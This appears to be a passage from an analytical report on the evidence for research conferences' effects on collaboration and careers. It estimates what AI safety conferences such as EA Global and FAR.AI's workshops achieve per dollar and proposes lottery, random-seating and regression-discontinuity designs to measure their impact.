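Comparing attendees with non-attendees can make a conference look very effective even if it only changes who gets the posts. Suppose 200 people compete for 60 posts, and 100 of them attend a conference. Each group would have got 30 posts without the conference, but attendees get 40 and the others get 20. Attendees are then 20 percentage points more likely to get a post, although the conference raised their chances by only 10 points and lowered the others' by 10. Randomly choosing who attends wouldn't fix this, because attendees' success would still reduce the others' chances.

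Participants in the CeMENT trial were competing with the whole profession, so few of the people they displaced would have been in the control group. The estimates are therefore probably not inflated much, but the trial can't show who lost out. If participants took posts that men would otherwise have held, the workshops still served their purpose of helping women advance, but they would have failed at a different goal, such as increasing the number of economists.

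The voucher led to about nine additional formal jobs among the 220 recipients in Beam's main sample. Beam thinks attendees in Bulan were unlikely to have taken jobs from other residents, since the voucher group was tiny compared with the municipality's 92,000 people. But the number of formal vacancies matters more than the number of residents. If nine other applicants missed out, some of them probably lived in Manila, where many attendees looked for work, and the study would not have detected their loss.

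A conference can increase the number of people in a field if it fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or if an employer meets someone so promising that the employer creates a post for her. A conference can also help employers fill posts sooner, or with people who suit them better. None of these studies measures how often research conferences have any of these effects.

The Ethiopian experiment comes closest to measuring both sides of the market, because it tracked employers as well as jobseekers. Over the following year, the invited firms hired about as many people as the control firms and had slightly more unfilled vacancies. The jobseekers who gained permanent work mostly found it with other employers. Those employers may have created new jobs or filled empty ones, but they may also have hired these jobseekers instead of other applicants, whom the researchers didn't follow.

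## What the evidence implies for AI safety conferences

None of the studies so far took place at an AI safety conference. How well their results transfer depends on what happens at these conferences and on how AI safety differs from fields such as political science and medicine.

### The conferences and their costs

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, a conference series for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The conferences cover other subjects besides AI safety, such as animal welfare, but AI safety groups go there to recruit and find collaborators. *EA Global 2026 applications now open* lists the purposes of EA Global as coordination, career growth and collaboration. The conferences offer two or three days of talks and workshops, though some attendees fill their schedules with one-on-one meetings instead.

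*A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), by Robert Harling, who leads the series, reports that 1,596 people attended in June 2025 and probably held more than 10,000 meetings. CEA also supports smaller EAGx conferences, which local organisers run mainly for newcomers. It is now adding the AI Horizons Forum, a conference specifically for AI safety, and took applications until 27 November 2026. *OllieBase's Shortform*, written on CEA's behalf, says the forum should help safety organisations grow by introducing them to people who could fill important jobs.

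FAR.AI, a research non-profit, holds workshops on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) says the series aims to help researchers and policy experts understand the risks and find promising research directions. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 300 participants, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) more than 200. Both workshops lasted two days and consisted largely of talks, which FAR.AI posted online. FAR.AI held the San Diego and Seoul workshops alongside big machine learning conferences, so many participants were probably travelling there anyway.

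The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds a larger conference in Paris. The 2025 edition was free and by invitation, after people submitted a statement of interest or proposed a talk (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI* (2026). That three-day event included a full-day governance workshop (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*).

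Two other conferences are smaller and also free. ILIAD is for researchers who take a mathematical approach to alignment. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*, a post by its organisers, describes plans for a five-day event in Berkeley in August 2026, where 150 to 200 people would propose and lead their own sessions. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research, advertises a one-day event in Oxford with room for 300 people and unlimited places online.

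CEA publishes the most detailed costs. According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, EA Global cost about $1,600 per attendee in 2024, or $1,300 after attendees' own contributions. By June 2025, the net cost in London was about $850. These figures may leave out some overheads. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) excluded staff salaries, software and office space, which would have added about 25 percent. If CEA still excludes salaries, it may have saved less than it appears, because it hired a production associate to do work it used to buy from contractors.

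Smaller events can be much cheaper. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports a cost of €387 for each of 517 attendees, down from €586 at the previous year's Dutch event. Arthur Malone, who coordinates EAGx conferences at CEA, puts their total costs in 2024 and 2025 at $70,000 to $280,000, including organisers' pay and travel support. He adds that a student who can book a cheap university building may change the projected cost by 30 percent. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* records $326,630 in grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for the 2025 ILIAD conference. If that conference was about the size planned for 2026, the grants came to roughly $1,600 to $2,200 per person.

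Most of what organisers know about the effects comes from attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) counts over 155,000 connections since 2018 and reports that attendees rate the conferences as five to six times more valuable than the best alternative use of their time. A connection is a person the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, which is a much weaker tie than co-authorship. CEA also asks attendees about concrete results three or four months later. For example, one person talked to staff at several AI safety organisations, applied for jobs and was offered the post of chief operating officer at a small one. But only 5 to 10 percent of attendees reply, and people with good news have more reason to. Even if everybody replied, there would be no comparison group, so nobody knows whether that person would have received a similar offer anyway,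 or who else would have received this one.

### The closest studies

| AI safety conference | Most similar setting in the research | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI workshops | Gordon Research Conferences, where selected scientists hear the same talks | One or two days instead of a week |
| ILIAD | Dagstuhl seminars for invited computer scientists | Open applications instead of invitations |
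| IASEAI | The annual political science meeting | A fifth of the size, with more countries and disciplines |
| EA Global and EAGx | Conversations at the Harvard symposium | Attendees choose whom to meet |
| AI Horizons Forum | Job fairs in Ethiopia | Much more specialised workers and jobs |
| TAIS | Computer science talks | Many people can watch from home |

These comparisons give different predictions. FAR.AI's workshops resemble both the Gordon conferences, whose attendees wrote more papers together afterwards, and the Dagstuhl seminars, which had no detectable lasting effect. The Dagstuhl study had a better control group than the Gordon study.

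At Scialog, nearly everyone competes for funding by writing a grant proposal with a new partner before going home. None of these organisers describes anything like this, so Scialog's very high rates of collaboration are a poor guide to what a typical AI safety conference achieves.

### How AI safety differs

AI safety is a small field, so established researchers already know many of their possible collaborators and see them often. Five of the speakers in San Diego spoke again at the London workshop three months later. CEA alone ran or supported 14 EA Global and EAGx conferences in 2024. Someone who misses one conference can go to another, which should reduce the effect of any single event.

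But the field is also young and takes in people from other disciplines, who may not know who works on their problem or who needs help. Conferences should therefore matter more for them, just as Scialog's small groups seemed to matter most when few participants knew one another. AI researchers also coauthor more than political scientists do and publish faster, so a conference has more coauthorships to influence and the results are visible sooner.

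Most of these conferences select their attendees. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026), who attended FAR.AI's London workshop as a newcomer, reports that the bar for getting in was higher than expected. Selection should make attendees more useful to one another. When cheap flights connected American chemists, joint papers rose most among pairs in which both chemists were more productive than their colleagues. But impressive people can usually find good collaborators without a conference, so selection probably raises the value of each new collaboration more than the number of collaborations that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

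Employers and funders attend many of these events. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group, reports that its staff met people from the funder Longview Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch and the UK government's AI safety institute at EA Global in London. The San Diego workshop included a panel of leading funders of alignment research. Their presence should increase the events' effect, since a good conversation is more likely to become a project if somebody there can pay for it. But a funder on a panel creates much less pressure to team up than a grant that has a deadline and requires a partner.

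For jobs, the main question is displacement. OllieBase reports a 2024 survey that asked a small number of people at effective altruist organisations how much money they would have wanted in exchange for losing their first-choice hire. For a junior post, they wanted about $51,000 on average to accept the second-best candidate and $272,000 to leave the post empty. For a senior post, the figures were $455,000 and $1.45 million. By these estimates, hiring the first choice instead of the second-best candidate is worth only 19 to 31 percent as much as filling a post that would have stayed empty.

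The survey also covered organisations outside AI safety, and, as one commenter pointed out, the respondents had reason to make their jobs sound important. Still, it shows why the number of hires is a poor measure of a conference's value, since ten hires who each displaced a slightly weaker candidate could be worth less to the field than two who filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty.

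At EA Global, participants choose most of their meetings themselves, whereas room assignments at Harvard were random. A researcher who picks the most relevant person from forty profiles should have a more productive conversation than one who talks to whoever is standing near the same poster. But that researcher could often have sent an email instead. Choosing meetings therefore makes a conversation more likely to lead to something but less likely to have needed a conference, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

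Participants' own choices may also leave some people out. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's anniversary post, Harling recalls that he mostly stuck with friends at his first EA Global, in 2019, and was surprised three years later when people began asking to meet him.

Many AI safety researchers already live near one another, particularly around San Francisco and London, which should considerably reduce the effect of conferences on collaboration. Of the 34 speakers listed in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 12 worked for Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, both based in London. Cancelling the political science meeting reduced coauthorship between people at different institutions but had no detectable effect on coauthorship between colleagues. People who work in the same city can easily meet without a conference, but for a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo, a conference may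 be the only chance to meet them.

AI safety researchers also share much of their work online, often long before a journal would publish it, and people can watch recorded talks without attending. This should lower the effect of conferences, but probably by less than one might expect. In the study of clashing computer science talks, all the papers were online, and people still cited a paper more often if they had been free to hear the talk. A paper also doesn't show what its authors plan to do next or where they are stuck. The Seoul workshop was off the record by default, which presumably made it easier to discuss such things.

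These differences should make the gains from attending vary more between participants. A newcomer who lives far from the hubs probably gains more than the average participant in the earlier studies, while a well-known researcher in Berkeley or London probably gains less.

### An example with 400 attendees

Suppose 400 people attend an AI safety conference and each has 20 conversations with different people. That makes 400 × 20 ÷ 2 = 4,000 conversations, since each involves two people. We can use the earlier studies to estimate in three ways how many additional collaborations would follow.

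Cancelling the political science meeting led to about 76 fewer coauthoring pairs among 4,203 participants. At the same rate per person, a conference of 400 would produce about 7 extra pairs (76 ÷ 4,203 × 400).

At Harvard, sharing a room raised the chance of a co-application by about 0.12 percentage points, but most people who shared a room never spoke. The estimate for a conversation was 0.92 extra co-applications per 100 conversations. At that rate, the 4,000 conversations would produce about 37 extra co-applications, compared with about 5 if each had only the effect of sharing a room.

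The table also shows the uncertainty in each estimate and the cost per extra pair. A 400-person conference would cost $640,000 at EA Global's 2024 cost of $1,600 per person, or about €155,000 at EAGxAmsterdam's €387 per person.

| Rate applied | Extra pairs | Approximate 95% range | Cost per pair, EA Global | Cost per pair, EAGxAmsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science, per attendee | 7 coauthorships | 0 to 12 | $89,000 | €21,000 |
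| Harvard, per same-room pair | 5 co-applications | −1 to 10 | $133,000 | €32,000 |
| Harvard, per conversation | 37 co-applications | −5 to 80 | $17,000 | €4,200 |

The two Harvard figures come from the same eight or so extra co-applications. Sharing a room produced only about 13 additional conversations for every 100 pairs, so dividing by conversations instead of pairs makes the rate nearly eight times as high. For a conference where 4,000 pairs talk, the higher figure is more relevant, but using it means assuming that none of those conversations would have happened without the conference. If half the pairs would have spoken on a video call anyway, the estimate falls from 37 to about 18.

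The political science figure measures whether a paper appears within about four years. That is a much harder test than a grant application within five weeks, and most grant applications fail. The figure also covers the effect of the whole meeting, including panels and dinners, on people who often work alone.

The estimate also changes by a factor of more than 10 depending on whether one scales the political science result by people or by pairs. The 4,203 participants formed about 8.83 million pairs, so the 76 lost coauthorships come to roughly 0.86 per 100,000 pairs. A conference of 400 has 79,800 pairs, so scaling by pairs gives about 0.7 extra coauthorships, while scaling by people gives about 7. Scaling by people makes more sense, because the number of projects a person can take on doesn't grow tenfold when ten times as many people attend, but nobody has tested this.

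Twenty conversations each may also be too many. If the 1,596 people in London held 10,000 meetings, each person had 12 or 13 on average. At that rate, 400 people would have 2,500 conversations, and the highest estimate would fall from 37 to 23. Unplanned chats would raise the number of conversations, though many of those are shorter and less focused than a booked meeting.

These figures can help rule out extremes, but they are not forecasts. They use rates from other fields, and their statistical ranges account only for chance variation within the original studies, not for differences between those settings and AI safety. Applying Scialog's rate for strangers in the same small group would give about 530 extra joint proposals, over 70 times the political science figure. Unless AI safety conferences work very differently from the others, or include a competition like Scialog's, a few to a few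 dozen extra collaborations is a more reasonable guess than several hundred.

Even those 7 extra coauthorships may partly replace papers that attendees would have written with other people. After the political science meeting was cancelled, participants wrote fewer papers with one another, but papers with outsiders appeared to make up for about three quarters of the loss. If the same happened here, only about 2 of the 7 coauthorships would add to the total, and each would cost roughly $350,000 at EA Global's prices. The three-quarters estimate is very imprecise, so the true cost could be much higher or lower.

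The budget also leaves out attendees' time. If 400 people each spend two and a half days at the conference, that is 1,000 days in total, excluding travel, or about 140 days for each of the 7 extra pairs and 27 for each of the 37. But people also attend to find jobs, get advice and hear about research, so attributing all the money and time to collaborations overstates what each one takes.

### What organisers could change

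Mentoring has the strongest evidence of helping careers, because the CeMENT workshops admitted applicants at random. An AI safety conference could copy their main features by grouping four or five newcomers with a senior researcher who has read their work, and giving each person an hour of discussion. CEA planned to spend more time in 2025 identifying mentors and the attendees who would benefit most from them. A single half-hour of general advice is a much weaker version of what CeMENT tested. Economists seeking tenure also face different obstacles from people entering AI safety.

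There is also good evidence, from the Harvard experiment and the comparison of Scialog schedules, that assigning people to small groups affects who works with whom. If an organiser assigns 400 people to groups of four for three half-hour rounds, and never puts the same two people together twice, each person meets nine others in an hour and a half, for a total of 1,800 introductions. Nine one-on-one half-hour meetings would take each person four and a half hours. Groups should consist mostly of people who don't know one another, since existing colleagues gain little from an introduction. There is little evidence, though, that such groups raise the total number of collaborations.

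Recommending contacts to newcomers is even cheaper. The evidence is a single experiment at an IT conference, where emailing newcomers a list of recommended contacts helped women but not men. An AI safety conference with an app for booking meetings could send similar lists at almost no cost, so moderate evidence is enough to justify trying it.

The case for favouring people outside the hubs is moderately strong, since the studies of the cancelled meeting and the cheap flights both suggest that conferences matter more for people who don't already work near one another. Organisers can act on this through admissions, travel grants and the choice of city. CEA has already changed its admissions bar to let in people who have skills the community lacks but little previous involvement. Harling reports that attendees used about 98 percent of the travel support CEA approved for London in 2025, compared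 with 70 to 75 percent in the past. This suggests less waste, but it doesn't show whether the recipients would have come without the money.

However, a conference made up entirely of the people who need it most would have few people worth travelling to meet. An unknown researcher from a distant university may gain a lot from meeting an expert, but the expert has less to gain from attending. Organisers might therefore invite some established researchers mainly to help others, and ask them to spend their time at the conference doing so.

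Attaching money to new collaborations is promising but untested. Scialog and the Harvard symposium both did this, but neither study varied the grants, so nobody knows how much the grants contributed. A funder could reserve, say, $100,000 for ten small projects by people who had never worked together, with applications due two weeks after the conference. This would almost certainly produce more joint applications. Whether it produced better research would depend on what the winners would have done instead, and some applicants would team up mainly to qualify.

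Matching people whose work partly overlaps has weaker support than its popularity suggests. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* tries to connect AI safety researchers with people in computer science, economics and political science, which is sensible if the field lacks their skills. But the Harvard evidence for partial overlap depends on about 13 people, and the same symposium produced more grant applications among people in the same area. An organiser could reasonably introduce an economist to a researcher who studies competition between AI companies, but this evidence is not a good reason to keep apart two people who work on the same problem.

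Organisers might also cut some talks to make room for meetings. CEA removed a stage from its 2024 Boston conference and spent about $55,000 less on audiovisual services than the year before. Only a couple of people complained about too few talks in the feedback survey. Shared sessions had no detectable effect on coauthorship in political science, but that estimate was imprecise, and talks help people notice research. The support for cutting talks is weak unless an organiser cares much more about collaboration than about spreading ideas.

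### Are they worth the money?

CEA believes that subsidising attendance is a good use of money, based on its feedback surveys and what attendees did afterwards. A better argument than the average rating is that a few large successes could pay for the whole event. Going by the survey of employers, a $640,000 conference would cover its costs if it filled one senior post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or if it produced 13 junior hires who were each better than the runner-up by the average margin. These are the employers' own valuations, but one senior post would still cover the cost if the true values were half as large.

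Some benefits also take longer to appear than any of the studies allowed for. Angelina Li volunteered at EA Global in 2017, and the head of events at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) noted that she had done well. Five years later, the head of events invited Li to apply for a job, which Li says in CEA's post changed her whole career. CEA would presumably have hired somebody else if the two had never met, so the story is better evidence that benefits can take years to appear than that they are large.

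Open Philanthropy classified its ILIAD grants as "capacity building", which suggests it was paying to develop the field, not just to produce papers. By that standard, a conference that produces seven coauthorships might still succeed if it persuades a few good mathematicians to work on alignment. None of the studies of research conferences measures how often attending one leads people to change fields.

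CEA has heard that some of the people organisers most want to attract don't apply because they fear their attendance isn't worth what it costs. CEA answers that they should trust its judgement, and that an extra attendee doesn't necessarily cost as much as the average one. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to attend a conference that will happen anyway, since the organisers have already paid for the venue, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether the conference should happen at all.

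CEA's evidence for that decision is still thin. In the comments on *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether CEA had considered assessing its impact through career changes and funding. Rory Fenton, who had just joined CEA to build up its evaluation work, replied that this was a top priority but that the work was at an early stage. The post mainly reports participation. For example, 2,943 people attended EA Global in 2025, up 28 percent on the year before, but that growth is a benefit only if attending helps people do something useful.

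If a researcher costs $160,000 a year, the same $640,000 could instead fund four researchers for a year. The conference would be the better use of the money only if its collaborations, hires and advice were together worth more than those four years of research. A handful of extra coauthorships probably wouldn't be enough, particularly if most of them displaced other work, but bringing in a few people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field could be enough.

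The case is therefore easier to make for a conference like EAGxAmsterdam, which cost about a quarter as much per person as EA Global did in 2024, than for an expensive one whose attendees mostly live in the same two cities. But a cheap conference with few employers or experienced researchers might produce fewer of the rare successes the argument depends on.

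## How an AI safety conference could measure its effect

Organisers of AI safety conferences decide who gets in, who sits with whom and, if they have an app, whom it recommends. If they make some of these decisions at random, they can measure effects that Campos and colleagues could study only because a hurricane cancelled a conference.

### Evaluations so far

Few AI safety programmes seem to have tried this. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes and fellowships. All score their applicants and reject most of them, but none had published outcomes for the rejected applicants or any other comparison group. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay looked up over 600 people from nine fellowships and found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. Many of them might have done so without the fellowship, since people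 usually apply because they already want to enter the field.

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the organising committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, ran the closest thing to a controlled study of a conference. They surveyed attendees and people from the effective altruism community who hadn't attended, shortly before the conference and again six months later. Of 20 measures, only donations changed differently in the two groups. Attendees gave about as much as before, while the others gave A$1,263 less. Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that the conference caused this, because some people donate once a year, just before the Australian tax year ends in June, and only the first survey covered June.

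Only 78 people completed both surveys. A commenter calculated that the study had a 23 percent chance of detecting a modest change on its attitude and behaviour scales, and that about 200 people in each group would raise this to 80 percent. The groups also differed from the start, with attendees knowing on average 12.9 people in the community well enough to ask for a favour, compared with 4.9 among the others. CEA's events team replied that it mainly hopes to help people find jobs and collaborators, and that much of the value probably comes from a few cases, which a survey like this would miss.

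Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two randomised trials of career advice rather than conferences. The organisation offered a one-hour call to a random half of 134 applicants and an online course to a random half of 321 others. It saw tentative signs of benefit after six months, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the research group Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods. More people in the control groups also failed to answer the second survey, so the remaining respondents were no longer a fair comparison.

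Randomising is worth this trouble because other methods can give badly wrong estimates. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) evaluated a programme meant to keep first-year students enrolled at an American university. Their randomised trial found no discernible effect, but their observational methods suggested a large and statistically significant benefit.

### Four designs

| Design | What chance decides | Comparison | Main outcome | Estimates the effect of |
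|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for places or travel grants | Which applicants get an offer | Winners and losers | Working in AI safety a year later | Attending |
| Random groups | Who shares a table | Pairs at the same table and at different tables | Coauthorship or co-application | Meeting one attendee instead of another |
| Random suggestions | Which good matches the app shows | Suggested pairs and withheld pairs | Booked meetings, then coauthorship | Meeting one attendee instead of another |
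| Admission cut-off | Nothing directly, but luck affects scores | Applicants just above and just below the cut-off | Working in AI safety a year later | Attending |

Only the lottery and the cut-off can tell a funder whether to pay for a conference, but the other two designs are cheaper.

### Lotteries

Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest admitting a random half of about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance. The organisers would admit or reject everybody else as usual.

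They would lose little by this, because nobody can rank borderline applicants reliably. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports in its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that a spot check of a few rejected applicants suggested it should probably have accepted them.

A year later, the organisers compare all the winners, including those who never came, with all the losers. This gives the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the difference in attendance rates between the two groups gives the effect of attending. If the outcome is collaboration, they should count only collaborations with people who got in outside the lottery, so that winners and losers have the same list of possible partners.

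Some people who lose the lottery will attend another conference instead, or get into the same one the following year, as happened at the CeMENT workshops. If 80 percent of winners attend and 10 percent of losers attend in one of these ways, the difference in outcomes between the groups will be only 70 percent of the effect of attending, and detecting it will take about twice as many people (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2).

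Losing the lottery can also discourage people. An attendee who commented on the Australian study pointed out that missing a conference your friends are at feels different from having no conference to attend. If some losers drift away from the field because of the rejection, the lottery will make the conference look more useful than it is.

The result applies only to borderline applicants, which is its biggest limitation. The same commenter suggested accepting 30 more people than there are places and then excluding 30 of the accepted applicants at random, so that the result would also cover the strongest applicants. One of the researchers thought the drawbacks would be too great. Organisers could reduce them by exempting speakers and volunteers, but they would still have to turn away some excellent people.

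Organisers can run a lottery for travel grants without rejecting any suitable applicants. They admit people as usual, then draw lots among those who asked for money. If 90 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers attend, the grants raised attendance by 40 percentage points. About 20 people in each group are enough to detect a difference that large, so organisers would quickly find out whether they are paying people who would have come anyway. Measuring how attendance affects careers is much harder. Because the grant changes attendance for only 40 percent of people, the study needs about six times as many participants as one in which every winner attends and no loser does.

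### Random groups and suggestions

To randomise groups, organisers can write down their requirements, such as a mix of specialties at each table and no existing colleagues together. A computer generates 1,000 seating plans that meet the requirements, and the organisers pick one at random. Scialog's organisers already generate many acceptable schedules, so they would only have to change how they pick one.

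Drawing the seating plan by lot also simplifies the analysis. Suppose 12 pairs who shared a table later apply for a grant together. The organisers take all the pairs who applied together, whether or not they shared a table, and count how many would have shared one under each of the other 999 plans. If only ten of those plans give 12 or more, a result this high would occur about 1 percent of the time if sharing a table had no effect. The test also accounts for each person belonging to many pairs.

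Random suggestions work in a similar way. Suppose the app finds 4,000 well-matched pairs among 400 attendees, or 20 per person. It randomly picks half of these pairs, suggests the two people in each to one another, and withholds the rest. The two halves are equally matched on average, so any difference in later collaboration comes from the suggestion. That difference would be smaller if attendees ignored the suggestions or found their withheld matches on their own.

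In both designs, new collaborations may displace others. Organisers can partly check this by also randomising who is put in a group. They could assign half the attendees to groups, give the rest free time, and compare the two halves' total collaborations, including those with outsiders. If the groups only change who works with whom, the totals should be about equal. Bapna and Funk did something similar at the IT conference by randomly choosing who received recommendations.

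### An admission cut-off

Organisers who don't want a lottery can use a regression discontinuity design, which Ploszaj applied to long flights. Thomas-Walters recommends it for AI safety fellowships, because programmes already have applicants' scores and can look up what they did next.

Suppose a conference admits everybody who scores at least 60 out of 100. Applicants with 59 and 61 are probably very similar, but those with 30 and 90 are not. The analysis therefore fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between the lines:

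*Y* = α + τ*A* + β*s* + γ*As* + ε

*Y* is the outcome, *A* equals 1 for people the conference admitted and 0 for the rest, and *s* is the score minus 60. α is the expected outcome for someone just below the cut-off, β and γ let the slope differ on each side, and ε is everything left over. τ is the jump, which is the effect of admission for someone right at the cut-off.

This design fails if admission depends on anything besides the score. The organisers of EAGxNYC, a conference in New York, favoured local applicants, and they report that most rejections were due to geography. Comparing everyone they accepted with everyone they rejected would therefore mostly compare New Yorkers with people from elsewhere. The design also fails if reviewers raise the scores of applicants they like to get them past the cutoff.

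A regression discontinuity design also needs more applicants than a lottery, because admission is correlated with scores, which makes their effects harder to separate. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off, it takes about four times as many applicants to get the same precision.

Like the lottery, this design does not directly measure the effect on the strongest applicants. One commenter on the audit, who has worked with the training programme ML4Good, expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job in the field without help. Neither offers data on this. The result at the cut-off is still what a funder needs to decide whether to add 50 places, but it is weaker evidence on whether to hold the conference at all.

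### How many people it takes

The number needed in each group depends on the baseline rate *p*₁ and the rate *p*₂ that organisers hope to detect:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For a rise from 0.16 to 0.28 percent of pairs, as at Harvard, the formula gives:

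7.84 × (0.0016 + 0.0028) ÷ 0.0012² ≈ 24,000 pairs in each group

The last four rows of the table use made-up rates.

| Outcome | Without | With | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair applies for a grant together (Harvard) | 0.16% | 0.28% | 24,000 pairs |
| Person writes with another participant (political science) | 13.2% | 15.6% | 3,350 people |
| Person works in AI safety a year later | 20% | 25% | 1,090 people |
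| Person works in AI safety a year later | 20% | 30% | 290 people |
| Person makes a major career change | 1% | 2% | 2,300 people |
| Suggested pair books a meeting | 5% | 10% | 430 pairs |

The Harvard experiment had only 6,702 same-room pairs, along with 19,962 different-room pairs. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the experiment had only about a 40 percent chance of a statistically significant result. An 80 percent chance would have required an experiment nearly three times as large.

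These figures treat pairs as independent, although one very sociable person can affect dozens of pairs. Boudreau and colleagues allowed for this dependence and got standard errors very similar to those from a method that ignores it. At a conference where a few well-known people attract most of the collaborators, the dependence could be stronger and the required sample larger.

A conference of 400 that assigns people to groups of four for three rounds creates 1,800 introductions. If each introduction has the same effect as sharing a room did at Harvard, organisers need about 15,000 introductions to measure the effect, or nine such conferences. A single conference would be enough if each has the same effect as a conversation did at Harvard, because organisers would then need only about 1,000. But the estimate for a conversation is very imprecise, and one conference would be too small if the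 true effect is half as large.

Measuring the effect of attending takes far more than one conference. A lottery among 60 people could reliably detect a rise from 20 to 53 percent in the share working in AI safety, but few people expect a weekend conference to have an effect that large.

Much smaller effects could still justify the money. At EA Global's 2024 cost of $1,600 per attendee, raising the share who work in the field from 20 to 22 percent would cost $80,000 for each additional person, which many funders might accept. Detecting that rise would take 6,500 people in each group. Organisers should publish the confidence interval and not treat a non-significant result as proof that a conference failed.

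### Pooling events

Organisers can get a larger sample by running the same lottery at many conferences. They compare winners with losers within each event and average the differences, so the events needn't be similar. Effective Altruism Global's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* lists nine events between the end of October 2026 and the end of May 2027, although AI safety is only one of their subjects.

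Suppose attending a conference raises the share of people who work in AI safety from 20 to 30 percent, and the attendance rate is 70 percentage points higher among lottery winners than losers. The share working in AI safety would then be seven points higher among winners. Detecting that difference would require about 570 people in each group, or 19 lotteries with 60 entrants each. At one lottery per conference and CEA's 2024 pace of 14 conferences a year, this would take about a year and a half. Smaller organisers would have to agree on shared definitions and combine their data.

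If the same people apply to several events, someone who loses the draw for one may win a place at another. Organisers could prevent this by drawing lots once for each person and applying the result to all the events that year, but this would be much harder on the losers, who would miss all of them.

Recording more common outcomes also helps. As the table shows, one conference is enough to test whether suggestions lead to more meetings. Organisers could ask after three months whether each pair has spoken again or exchanged a draft. But these outcomes are worth less, because most conversations don't lead to a project.

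Before anybody looks at the data, organisers should publish their main outcome, the date they will measure it and how they will analyse it. This guards against the multiple testing problem that weakens the Harvard results on joint papers, and makes an unflattering result harder to drop quietly. The two trials by Animal Advocacy Careers show that a small organisation can do this.

### What to record

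AI safety researchers publish many of their results as online posts, so counting only journal articles would miss a lot of joint work. A reasonable schedule would be:

- **After three months:** follow-up meetings, job applications and grant applications.
- **After one year:** joint papers and posts, grants won, and hires.
- **After three years:** joint papers and posts again, and whether the person still works in AI safety.

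The main measure of collaboration should be whether two people have produced anything together, since a few prolific pairs can dominate a count of papers. Organisers should also record each person's collaborations with people who weren't at the conference, because Ginther and Na found most of CeMENT's benefit in those collaborations.

The measurements have to include applicants who didn't get in, and they have little reason to answer surveys. In the Australian study, about 42 percent of each group dropped out between the two surveys, despite several reminders and a donation of A$50 to a charity of their choice. Public records work better. Ginther and colleagues used CVs, university websites and LinkedIn to trace the CeMENT applicants up to 14 years later, and found all but seven. Whoever classifies people's jobs from these records shouldn't know who attended.

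Job applications don't appear in public records, so organisers would still need a short survey for those. They could pay everyone in the lottery to answer it.

Applicants' records can't show whether the person hired displaced another candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Managers may overrate the people they chose, but their answers would help separate posts that would have stayed empty from those a runner-up would have filled.

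### Spillovers, fairness and privacy

A conference can affect people who don't attend. Winners may pass on advice or introduce a losing friend to an employer, which makes the two groups' outcomes more alike, so comparing them understates the benefit. If winners take jobs that losers would otherwise have got, the comparison overstates the benefit. Organisers can ask losers whether they heard about the conference from attendees, but this doesn't measure competition for jobs.

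A bigger trial could test whether attendees benefit at the expense of other applicants. Organisers might offer places to a quarter of the lottery applicants in some specialties and to three quarters in others. If applicants who lose the lottery do worse in the specialties with more winners, the winners are probably taking jobs that the losers would otherwise have got. This works only if the specialties have fairly separate job markets, and it would need far more applicants than a simple lottery.

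Some people find lotteries unfair because a better applicant can lose to a worse one. In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of the research fellowship MATS also objects that advanced AI may arrive within a few years, so every cohort counts, and that MATS's volunteer mentors want to choose their own fellows. His objection is serious for a fellowship with few mentors but weaker for a conference, where an attendee takes up much less of anyone's time, and it doesn't apply to random seating.

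A lottery is easiest to defend when a conference has more suitable applicants than places and says in advance that it will draw lots. CeMENT told both winners and losers that it had chosen participants at random. Organisers could also promise losers a place the following year. That would be kinder, but organisers would have only one year to compare winners with losers who had not yet attended, so they would learn less about whether people stay in the field.

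Evaluators also need permission to track applicants. The Harvard organisers told applicants beforehand that they would study how teams formed and collect data on who interacted with whom. Using old application scores is harder because, as Thomas-Walters points out, applicants supplied their information for an admission decision. She recommends getting fresh consent or documenting a legitimate reason for using the data, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

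In such a small field, a job title and a city may identify someone even after names are removed. A list of rejected applicants could embarrass people if an employer saw it, and some attendees may not want anyone to know whom they met. An outside evaluator could hold the data, keep it from anyone who hires or awards grants, and publish only totals.
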